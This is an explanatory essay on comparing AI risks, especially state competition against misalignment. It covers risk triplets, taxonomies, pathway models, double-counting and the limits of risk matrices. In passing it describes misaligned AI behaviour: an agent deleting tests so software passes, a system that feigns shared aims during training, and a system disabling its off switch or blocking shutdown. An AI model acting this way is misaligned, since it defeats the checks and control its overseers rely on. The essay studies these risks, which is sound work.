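# Comparing different kinds of AI risk, from competition between states to misaligned systems

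## What is being compared when AI risks are compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do large-scale harm in several ways. Terrorists could use it to make weapons, states could go to war over it, and AI systems could come to act against the people who run them. Comparative risk assessment compares these dangers so that a government or funder with limited money and time can decide what to work on first. Engineers have done this for decades with dam failures, air crashes and reactor accidents. This is harder with AI because most of the events being compared have never happened.

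The United States faced a choice of this kind in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies backed a coordinated slowdown on safety grounds and President Donald Trump refused. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed the refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, led the call for a slower pace, but he wanted the US to slow down only as far as it could without China catching up.

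In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He added that coming second would increase the dangers from adversaries. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

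Politics aside, the choice is between a faster national programme and a slower one with more safety testing. The faster programme may keep the country ahead of its rival, but it puts less-tested systems into use. The slower one gives engineers time to find faults but may let the rival catch up. Both options carry risk, as options normally do. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) concludes from this that nobody can call a risk acceptable or unacceptable in isolation. A large risk may be worth taking if it comes with the best available option, and a small one may not be if a safer option offers the same benefit. Whether an AI programme is too dangerous therefore depends on what the alternative is.

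### Risk as a list of scenarios

For Kaplan and Garrick, someone who asks about a risk is asking three things. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk R is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example in which the scenario is a fire or explosion, the likelihood is 0.01 per cent, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a damaged reputation. The consequence can have several parts in different units. Severity means how bad the consequence is if the harm occurs, whatever its likelihood.

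A hazard is a source of danger, and the same hazard can pose a large or a small risk. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, and a person crossing it runs a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on a liner. People who discuss AI often lose this distinction. Developers publish scores for what their models can do in areas such as biology or hacking, and readers mistake a high score for a high risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capabilities are sources of risk and that the scores are among the inputs to a risk estimate. To estimate the risk, an analyst also has to know who could get hold of the model, what they would want to do with it and which safeguards stand in their way.

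Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI takeover from past frequency, because none has happened. Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, which they defined by comparison with a lottery. Someone who gives an event a probability of 10 per cent is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a number from 1 to 100 out of a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. This definition lets people state a probability for something that will happen once or never, but it doesn't make that probability well founded.

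Many people reduce all this to one number, the expected value, by multiplying the probability of each scenario by its damage and adding up the results. Expected value is one of the measures in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. Two imaginary AI programmes show what this number leaves out. Programme A has a 10 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing 10 million. Programme B has a 1 per cent chance of causing 200,000 deaths and no other way to fail.

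| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of at least 10,000 deaths | 10.01% | 1% |
| Chance of at least 200,000 deaths | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance of at least 10 million deaths | 0.01% | 0% |

Programmes A and B have the same expected number of deaths. But A is ten times as likely as B to kill 10,000 people or more, B is a hundred times as likely as A to kill 200,000 or more, and only A can kill 10 million. Kaplan and Garrick plotted this kind of risk as a curve, with the amount of damage on the horizontal axis and the probability of at least that much damage on the vertical axis. They held that when two curves cross, as these do, one cannot readily say which risk is bigger.

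A minister still has to pick one. Kaplan and Garrick recognised this and described how a utility function, a rule that gives every level of damage a value, would turn each curve into a single figure. They warned that this loses a great deal of information. Looking at the whole list first makes the real judgement explicit, namely how much worse 10 million deaths are than 10,000. Multiplying probability by deaths treats them as exactly a thousand times worse, and many people would disagree.

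Any list of scenarios is also incomplete. Critics of reactor safety studies worried about accidents nobody had thought of, and most attempts to quantify AI risk draw the same complaint. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a category for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. They denied that the gap counts against any one option in particular, because the analysis of every alternative has it too. Forecasts of an AI disaster involve guesswork, but so do forecasts of what a victorious rival would do, so guesswork is not a reason to dismiss only the first kind. The probability of "other" scenarios can still differ between the two options, and it may well be higher for a programme that builds stranger systems faster.

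### Five kinds of AI risk

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,612 AI risks from 65 classifications and found that writers used similar terms inconsistently. Five terms matter most for comparing the risks of competition between states with those of misaligned systems.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. A terrorist group that gets an AI model to help it design a pathogen is misusing the model, which may be working exactly as its makers intended.

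Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that conflict with those of its designers, its users or people at large. For example, an AI agent told to make a piece of software pass its tests might delete the tests. The harm in that case is trivial, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a more serious one, in which a system appears to share its makers' aims during training and shows different ones after release, when it is capable enough to act on them.

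Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. It may come suddenly, if one very capable system acts before anyone can respond. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also describes a gradual form, in which firms replace workers with AI until most people can no longer earn a living and have lost their autonomy. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but either can occur without the other. An engineer who can switch off a misaligned chatbot still has control of it, and a society might gradually give up control to systems that each do exactly what their owners ask.

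Structural risk comes from the way many actors and systems interact, so no single one of them is to blame. One example is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which Chin recounts. One very large order, followed by selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, wiped almost $1 trillion off share values. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. Grey and Segerie call much the same group of risks "systemic risks" and include slower changes such as mass unemployment.

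State competition is rivalry between states to build and use advanced AI first, including the conflict and dominance it may lead to. A government that believes its rival is months away from a decisive system might bomb the rival's data centres and start a war, even if no AI system malfunctions. Chin calls such a war a second-order effect because the race raises tensions to the point where almost any incident could start the fighting.

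State competition is hard to compare with other AI risks because it is also a risk factor, a condition that makes other risks more likely or worse. Slattery and colleagues define "competitive dynamics" partly by the greater chance that racing developers or states release unsafe systems, and Grey and Segerie count races among the "amplifiers" of every other risk. If a state in a hurry skips its safety tests and releases a misaligned system that its operators cannot stop, the catastrophe could be counted under both state competition and misalignment. Kaplan and Garrick asked for mutually exclusive categories so that the same event is not counted twice. The usual categories of AI risk overlap, so anyone who ranks them has to say where the shared cases are counted.

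### Catastrophic and existential risk

Two further terms classify risks by severity alone. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Grey and Segerie use the word for harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. Because Chin's figure counts deaths and theirs counts everyone affected, an estimate of "catastrophic risk" under one definition cannot replace an estimate under the other.

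An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, but it was not an existential catastrophe because Europe recovered. A world government that crushed all dissent and could never be removed would count as one, even if most people survived its rise. Grey and Segerie list such a regime alongside extinction and permanent disempowerment by AI.

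So the cause of a disaster does not determine how severe it is. A war over AI might kill tens of millions and leave survivors who rebuild, or it might let the winner establish a permanent dictatorship. A misaligned system might end human life, or it might wreck one country's power grid before engineers shut it down. The word "existential" describes the severity of an outcome, the x in the triplet, and does not specify its likelihood, p.

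### Larger, more urgent, or more worth working on

People who argue about AI priorities often treat three questions as one: which risk is larger, which is more urgent, and where extra effort would do the most good.

The size of a risk depends on the probabilities and consequences of the scenarios it includes. How often people write about a risk is poor evidence of its size. Slattery and colleagues collected documents that classify AI risks, and found that 48 per cent mention AI that pursues its own goals and 21 per cent mention competitive dynamics. Those figures measure how much attention the classifiers gave each risk.

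Urgency depends on when the harm might come and how long it can still be prevented. A developer must finish pre-release testing by the release date, whereas diplomats can keep improving a crisis hotline for years. A smaller risk can therefore deserve attention first. Irreversible harm complicates this, because nobody can learn from the first mistake. For this reason some researchers, Grey and Segerie report, would prioritize preventing even improbable existential disasters while also dealing with present harms, but others dispute that balance.

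Risks can also be compared by tractability, meaning how much of a risk a given amount of extra effort would remove. Kaplan and Garrick raised this when they asked whether the money for a safer design might reduce risk more if spent on cars or drinking water. Suppose a certain war has a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people, and a certain accident has a 2 per cent chance of killing as many. A year's funding would lower the chance of the war to 9.9 per cent or the chance of the accident to 1 per cent. The war is five times as large a risk, but spending the money on the accident would prevent ten times as many expected deaths.

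Clayton's remark about not being first concerns the size of a risk. Whether the United States should slow down also depends on how much a particular slowdown would raise that risk, which may be less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work, for example by training their models on the output of American models. Suppose this borrowing saves them six months. If American companies then held each new model back for six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the US lead more, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough and depend on how much Chinese firms borrow, but if they are close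 to right, a government could regard losing the race as the greatest danger and still choose the delay. By the same reasoning, someone who fears misalignment most should oppose the delay if six months of tests would find nothing.

Some people think the gravest danger is what states may do to one another with AI or to obtain it, and that a country is safer in the lead. Others worry most about misaligned systems, and think a state that builds one it cannot control endangers everyone, including itself.

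## How can state competition and misalignment be described in the same terms?

A war over AI would start with government decisions, whereas an AI takeover would start with a machine's actions. Most lists of AI risks put the two under separate headings and describe them in different words, which makes them hard to compare. Chin set out to describe six catastrophic risks in the same terms. One of them, "geopolitical risk", is the danger that a race to develop AI leads to war, so it covers the conflict side of state competition. Another, "sudden loss of control", is the danger that an AI system quickly becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, and then acts against people. This is the most extreme form misalignment could take. The other four are AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, gradual loss of control and environmental damage.

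### Seven dimensions

Chin gives each risk a value on seven dimensions. "Variable" marks a dimension that is not specific to the risk in question.

| Dimension | Question | Geopolitical risk | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? | Unintentional | Variable |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something people do not want, or fail at something they do want? | Variable | Competent |
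| Entity | Do people act, or AI systems, or both? | Variable | AI |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause the harm, or do several cause it by interacting? | Variable | Single agent |
| Linearity | Does the harm follow a direct chain, or come through feedback and cascades? | Non-linear | Linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spread to outsiders? | Externalized | Internalized |
| Order | Does the harm come directly from AI, or from reactions to its effects? | Second-order | First-order |

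In each of the first four rows one entry is "variable", so only the last three rows give a direct contrast. The entry for reach is doubtful. Chin calls a harm internalized if it stays mostly with the people and organisations involved in the activity that causes it. Human extinction would kill billions of people who had no part in building the system, so sudden loss of control ought to count as externalized too, which leaves linearity and order as the only direct contrasts.

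In a linear risk, each step leads to the next. For example, a developer trains a superintelligent system with harmful aims, and the system makes a plan and carries it out. A race between states is non-linear because each side reacts to the other. If China builds a large data centre, American officials may decide that China is about to pull ahead, and so speed up their own programme. Chinese officials may then see the American response as proof that they were right to hurry. Chin draws here on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work.

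The order of a harm describes how directly AI causes it. If automation puts millions of people out of work, their unemployment is a first-order effect and the political unrest that follows is a second-order one. War is also a second-order effect, because the AI race frightens governments, which then go to war. A harm can be non-linear without being second-order. For example, the stock market crash of 2010 was a direct result of trading, but it grew through feedback as each set of sales led to more.

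Chin matches these values with ways of managing the risk. If an AI system is dangerous because it is competent, its developer can test its capabilities before releasing it, but such a test would not reveal that two governments were about to misread each other. For non-linear risks, Chin suggests methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for both broken parts and unsafe interactions between the parts of a system.

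The values also depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Chin classifies geopolitical risk as unintentional, which fits a war that neither side wanted but not a government that wins the race and deliberately uses its AI to rule everyone else. Chin mentions AI-enabled authoritarian control elsewhere, as related to AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, and classifies those weapons as intentional, linear and first-order. So the two outcomes that people fear from state competition, war and domination, get almost opposite descriptions. Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective, and the values for a single risk can also shift. For gradual loss of control, the detailed entry leaves competency and order as variable, while the summary table lists them as competent and first-order.

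### From hazard to harm

Chin also breaks each risk into a pathway, in which a hazard leads to an event and the event has consequences. In an AI-assisted biological attack, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. These steps show where somebody could intervene. For example, a developer might remove the capability, or a health service might prepare to contain the outbreak.

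For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is the AI creating bioweapons and building drones, and the consequence is human extinction. For geopolitical risk, the hazard is a destabilized geopolitical environment, the event could be almost anything, and the consequence is international conflict and war.

Chin finds the geopolitical hazard hard to name. Elsewhere in the framework, a hazard is often something that can do good as well as harm, such as a model's extensive knowledge of biology, which can help a medical researcher or a terrorist. A destabilized world is bad in itself, so a pathway that starts with it starts partway through. The event is also hard to specify, because nobody can say in advance which incident will start a war. Chin attributes these difficulties mainly to the war being a second-order effect.

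An analyst could avoid the first difficulty by starting earlier in the chain of events. Suppose the hazard is an AI system that could give its owner a decisive military advantage. Its owner might use it to deter an attack or to launch one. A rival government learns of the system and fears defeat, tension rises, an incident occurs, and a war begins. The destabilized environment is now a step between the hazard and the war. The war and the takeover can then begin with the same system, but in the takeover the system acts on its own aims, while in the war governments act on their beliefs about it. Those beliefs may be false, so a rumour of a breakthrough could start the war even if the system did not work.

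The pathway for sudden loss of control has a different weakness. Its hazard is easy to name, but Chin takes the event from a work of fiction and observes that arguments for such a takeover typically leave out the physical steps. Proponents of these arguments believe that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence, so they focus on not building one or on aligning it first. The pathway to war has better evidence for its later steps. Historians know a good deal about how incidents turn into wars, but the claim that an AI race will cause the next war is a conjecture.

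Chin's historical precedent for sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of September 1973. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his party had increased its share of the vote, and a military dictatorship followed for 17 years. The plotters were capable and worked in secret, and Allende could do little to stop them. A scheming AI might have the same advantages. Chin's precedent for geopolitical risk is the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but their rivalry did much of its harm by making wars that also had local causes, such as those in Vietnam and Afghanistan, larger and more intense.

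Chin assigns no probabilities or severities. The framework can show how two risks differ, but it cannot rank them.

### Human causes and machine causes

Slattery and colleagues used a simpler scheme for their database, the AI Risk Repository. They recorded whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment (when people start using the system). A risk that fits neither option on a question goes under "other". They classified each risk as its source document described it, so their figures show how people describe AI risks, which may differ from how the harm would happen.

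The two risks are near opposites in who or what causes them. Human decisions or actions are the cause in 68 per cent of the entries on competitive dynamics, and AI systems in 11 per cent. For AI that pursues its own goals, the figures are 9 per cent human and 72 per cent AI. The percentages for competitive dynamics come from a small sample of at most two dozen entries, about 1 per cent of the risks in the database.

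Slattery and colleagues call a harm intentional if it is the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal can belong to the AI. On this definition, a system that disables its off switch to finish a task does so intentionally, even though its makers did not intend it to. Half of the database's entries on AI pursuing its own goals therefore count as intentional and only 13 per cent as unintentional, while those on competitive dynamics split evenly, at 42 per cent each. A search for intentional harms would return misaligned systems as well as terrorists and aggressive governments.

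Timing does little to distinguish state competition from misalignment, because about half the entries in each category have no clear time. A race can put pressure on developers both before and after release, and a system can acquire bad aims in training and act on them years later.

Allowing only one cause per risk makes mixed cases hard to classify. If a state rushes to release a misaligned system without testing it, both the AI and the people who skipped the tests cause the resulting harm. Someone classifying such a case has to choose human, AI or "other", and the choice would depend on how the original writer described the risk.

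### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends in human extinction or permanent decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

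The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment illustrates a decisive catastrophe. The owners of a superintelligence tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, which make it more capable, and uses its new abilities to acquire factories and power stations and to prevent people from switching it off. The damage has a single source, spreads to every part of society and gets harder to stop as the system gains resources and abilities. In an accumulative catastrophe, the damage has many sources. Each affects a few areas, such as finance or the news, and they become dangerous by making one another worse.

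Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technologies and financial systems. Then an AI-driven cyber attack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and countries are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

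In this story, rivalry between states divides the world economy years before the disaster and turns into war at the end. An analyst who attributed the whole catastrophe to war because the wars came last would miss the earlier economic division, the cyber attack and the unemployment.

The decisive and accumulative hypotheses do not simply correspond to misalignment and state competition, respectively. Thousands of slightly misaligned systems might erode human control over decades, while a nuclear war between racing states might be over in an afternoon. Such a war would fit neither hypothesis well, because it would be abrupt but no superintelligence would have started it. Kasirzadeh does, however, compare accumulative risk to the nuclear arms race, in which each new weapon added a little to the danger.

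Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. Covid-19, for example, began as an outbreak in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but the world recovered from the pandemic's disruption, so it is only weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. An accumulative route to catastrophe is more plausible than an accumulative route to existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh allows for this by offering "accumulative AI catastrophic risk" as a weaker version of the claim.

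For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the international system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share warnings, as financial regulators do. Central control would need the cooperation of the states that are racing. Even without war, their rivalry could make a decisive catastrophe more likely by blocking an agreement that might have prevented it.

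### Is state competition a risk or a cause of other risks?

Part of the difficulty is that "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. People who call an AI takeover a risk mean an event, while people who call insufficient testing a risk mean a cause. State competition can be a risk in either sense, since a war between the competitors is an event and the race that leads up to it is a cause.

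Grey and Segerie emphasise the cause, and list races as an amplifier rather than under misuse, misalignment or systemic risk. They chose those three categories to help show where people could intervene. But governments can intervene in races too, so leaving races out of those categories does not make them less worth working on.

A risk factor of this kind has no probability of catastrophe of its own that an analyst could simply look up. Its size is a difference between two totals:

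contribution of the factor = total risk as things stand − total risk with the factor removed

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, treats war between great powers as an existential risk factor. Such a war might lead governments to build weapons worse than any they have now, for instance, or leave the survivors too weak to cope with a later disaster. *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview with Ord about his book *The Precipice*, reports his estimate that great-power war "effectively" poses more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. He puts the risk from all natural causes combined, including asteroids and volcanoes, lower than that.

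Ord puts the total existential risk for the century at one in six, or about 16.7 per cent. On his figures, ruling out great-power war would lower that by a percentage point or more, which is at least 6 per cent of the total. He gives AI about ten percentage points, based on a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity and a 20 per cent chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. The AI figure covers the catastrophes in which AI is what finally takes control away from people. Some of these may also be counted in the war figure, which measures how much the total risk would fall if there were no such war.

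These are one person's rough judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates. He made them in 2020, when he thought a war between great powers that decade was almost unthinkable. He later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed the situation. Great-power war is also only one part of state competition. Two states might race for twenty years without going to war and still release a dangerous system because neither would stop to test it.

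### Counting the same catastrophe twice

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong when an analyst mixes the two kinds of figure. Two states have an 80 per cent chance of racing to build advanced AI. If they race, the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 12 per cent and the chance of a catastrophic war is 2 per cent. If they do not race, the chances are 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The two catastrophes cannot both happen.

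Multiplying each chance by the chance that its circumstances occur gives the following totals, in percentage points. For example, the top left figure is 80 per cent of 12.

| | Misalignment catastrophe | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a race | 9.6 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Without a race | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 10.6 | 1.7 | 12.3 |

Misalignment accounts for 10.6 points and war for 1.7 when counted by final cause. That count alone makes misalignment look about six times as large a problem as state competition.

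Now suppose that diplomats could prevent the race altogether. The total risk would fall from 12.3 per cent to 5.5 per cent, the figure for a world without a race. This reduction of 6.8 percentage points is four times the figure in the war column. Only 1.2 of those points come from preventing wars. The other 5.6 come from preventing misalignment catastrophes that would have happened because the states rushed.

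If engineers solved alignment instead, and the chance of war stayed the same, they would remove all 10.6 points of misalignment risk. Adding the 6.8 points from preventing the race gives 17.4, which is more than the whole risk, because the sum double-counts the 5.6 points that either achievement alone would remove. Together, the two would remove 11.8 points, leaving a 0.5 per cent chance of a war that would happen even without a race.

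The value of each achievement therefore seems to depend on which comes first. If the engineers succeed first, preventing the race removes only another 1.2 points. If the diplomats succeed first, solving alignment removes only another 5 points. An analyst could split the shared 5.6 points equally, giving the diplomats 4.0 points and the engineers 7.8. These add up to 11.8, but the equal split is an accounting convention, and neither figure measures how many points would be removed if only one group succeeded.

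The number of points assigned to state competition depends on which catastrophes the analyst counts. Counting only the wars gives 1.7 points. Counting every catastrophe that happens during a race gives 11.2 of the 12.3 points in the top row of the table, which would rank state competition above misalignment, with its 10.6 points. But 4.4 of those 11.2 points would have remained even if the states had not raced, so counting only the catastrophes that the race causes gives 6.8 points.

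The figure of 6.8 also depends on the assumption that the race itself raises the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 5 to 12 per cent. Part of that rise might have another cause, such as rapid technical progress, which could both lead states to race and leave researchers less time to make systems safe. If stopping the race would lower the chance only from 12 to 9 per cent, because progress would stay fast, then preventing the race would remove 3.6 points instead of 6.8. Researchers can use formal models of races to estimate the effect from the rivals' incentives, but these models also require assumptions.

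The assumption that only one catastrophe can happen matters much less. If the war and the misalignment catastrophe were independent within each row, the total would be 12.1 per cent instead of 12.3.

### Rules for a comparison

To avoid these mistakes, a comparison of state competition with misalignment needs a few rules:

1. Count every catastrophe once, under a heading chosen by a rule that is fixed in advance. Chin imagines a race that leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyber attack on an autonomous weapons system. An analyst could file the result under state competition or under misuse, but has to treat similar cases alike.

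2. Keep risk factors in a separate account. The contribution of a race is a difference between two totals, so it should never go into the same sum as the catastrophes. Adding Ord's figure for great-power war to his figure for AI would break this rule.

3. Describe the world without the factor. "No race" could mean that both states keep to a treaty, that one of them drops out while the other carries on, or that both go more slowly. Each would leave a different amount of risk, and the second might leave the world with a single dominant power.

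4. Use the same period and the same threshold of severity on both sides. The chance that a war kills several million people this decade is not comparable with the chance that AI ends human life this century.

5. When two measures would operate together, work out the total risk again with both in place. In the example that gives 0.5 per cent, whereas subtracting the two separate benefits from 12.3 would give a risk below zero.

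## What common scale can hold deaths, lost freedom and lost futures?

Comparing state competition with misalignment requires the same threshold of severity for both. This is difficult because the possible harms are not limited to deaths. A war over AI might kill 20 million people and leave the survivors free, while a misaligned system might kill far fewer but take away everyone's control of the future. To say which outcome is worse, an analyst needs a scale that measures both deaths and loss of control.

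### Severity levels

The simplest scale is a list of levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic", with a description of each level for every kind of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used five such levels in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 experts to rate AI risks. MIT FutureTech, a research group behind the survey, defines the top level as one that includes more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, and authoritarian lock-in. An expert can therefore rate both a war and a dictatorship without deciding how many deaths would be as bad as a dictatorship.

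The definitions already reflect that judgement, at least roughly. Their top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies a rate of $100,000 per death. A regulator who valued a life at $10 million would equate a million deaths with $10 trillion. The top level also has no upper limit, so a war with two million dead and the extinction of humanity both score 5.

Severity levels form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or an hour. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that addition and multiplication are undefined on such a scale, although risk analysts do both nearly all the time.

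The usual mistake is to number the levels from 1 to 5 and take an average. Suppose one risk is certain to cause severe harm (level 4), and another has an even chance of causing negligible harm (level 1) or catastrophic harm (level 5):

certain severe harm: 1 × 4 = 4.0

even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 5) = 3.0

Suppose "negligible" means no deaths, "severe" means 10,000 and "catastrophic" means 10 million. The certain harm then kills 10,000 people, while the even chance has an expected death toll of 5 million, 500 times as many. Averaging the levels makes the certain harm look worse because it treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as the same size as the step from level 1 to level 2.

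Numbering the levels differently can reverse the order. Krisper lists several ways analysts number five levels, including 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With those numbers, the certain harm scores 8 and the even chance scores 8.5, although neither risk has changed.

Averaging on a five-level scale can also hide a possible catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm, 30 per cent of minor, 30 per cent of substantial, 15 per cent of severe and 5 per cent of catastrophic, for an average of 2.55. A risk with chances of 15, 35, 30, 20 and 0 per cent has the same average but no chance of catastrophe.

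Severity levels can sometimes rank two risks without arithmetic. If risk A is at least as likely as risk B to reach each level, and more likely to reach some level, then A is worse however far apart the levels are. This test cannot rank the certain harm against the even chance, just as it could not rank the two AI programmes with crossing curves. The certain harm is more likely to be at least severe (100 per cent against 50), but the even chance is more likely to be catastrophic (50 per cent against 0).

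Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, defend ordinal scales on the grounds that exact scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. They ranked types of harm by how reported incidents are spread over the severity levels, and found political and physical harms the most concentrated. The ranking held up when they varied the order of severity and added errors to the data. However, their measure is closely related to an older index that averages ranks, and averaging ranks gives every step up the scale the same weight. The method also needs past incidents, so it can't cover an AI takeover or a war over AI.

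### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents one for AI systems, with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, from odds of 1:1 down to less than one in a trillion. When assessors think of several scenarios for the same group of features, the tool reports the highest rating rather than the average, so mild scenarios cannot offset a terrible one. But a system with fifty ways to cause a catastrophe may get the same headline rating as a system with one, though a separate table shows how many scenarios fall in each cell.

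*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) makes four objections to such grids, including poor resolution. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because it gives very different risks the same rating. The matrix for AI systems, for example, puts both a 12 per cent chance and a 45 per cent chance in its top band of likelihood.

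Cox also showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. In an example of his that Krisper retells, one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the ten-pound spill would get a higher severity rating and so count as the bigger risk. Yet the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

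Such errors become systematic when severe harms are rare and mild ones are frequent. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's proof, which uses a four-cell matrix. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 gets a medium rating because its severity is high, but its risk, severity times frequency, is only 0.035. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 gets a low rating, but its risk is 0.14, four times as large. Every medium hazard in this example is a smaller risk than every low one, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random than following the matrix. AI risks may well follow this pattern, since chatbots make small errors every day and people expect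 a takeover to be far rarer.

Cox's other two objections concern how people use matrices. He argued that the ratings cannot show where to spend money. For instance, a programme that halves a risk may leave it in the same cell, while a much smaller improvement may move another risk across a boundary. He also argued that the inputs are ambiguous. If a war might kill 10,000 people or 100 million, two competent analysts could put it in different columns and give it opposite ratings.

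Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's criticism on 12 infections that can spread through donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, so the matrix separated risks as poorly as Cox had warned. But it didn't put any of the real infections in the wrong order. The researchers produced a reversal only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that managers should keep matrices as an aid but shouldn't base decisions on the ratings alone.

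Their data also show why replacing a matrix with multiplication doesn't remove the judgement. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and Epstein-Barr virus a severity of 100. About one donor in a million had HIV and nine in ten had Epstein-Barr, so multiplying severity by frequency makes the risk from Epstein-Barr 900 times as large as the risk from HIV. Anyone who finds that absurd must think the severity numbers are wrong, or that multiplication is the wrong rule.

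MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots 24 AI risks on a matrix-like chart, with average severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. The average already includes likelihood, so a catastrophe's low probability lowers its position on both axes. A risk with a 95 per cent chance of negligible harm and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would have an average severity of 1.2 and a 5 per cent likelihood of significant harm. It would appear in the bottom left corner, among the risks that seem to matter least.

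### Counting deaths, money and existential catastrophes

Expected deaths are a better basis for arithmetic, because two deaths are twice as many as one. But this scale gives no weight to a dictatorship that takes power without bloodshed, and the same expected toll can come with very different chances of disaster, as the earlier example of two AI programmes showed. Money can cover more kinds of harm, including damaged power grids and lost wages, but somebody then has to put a price on a life and on a free election. A scale based on property losses also gives most weight to the places with the most property.

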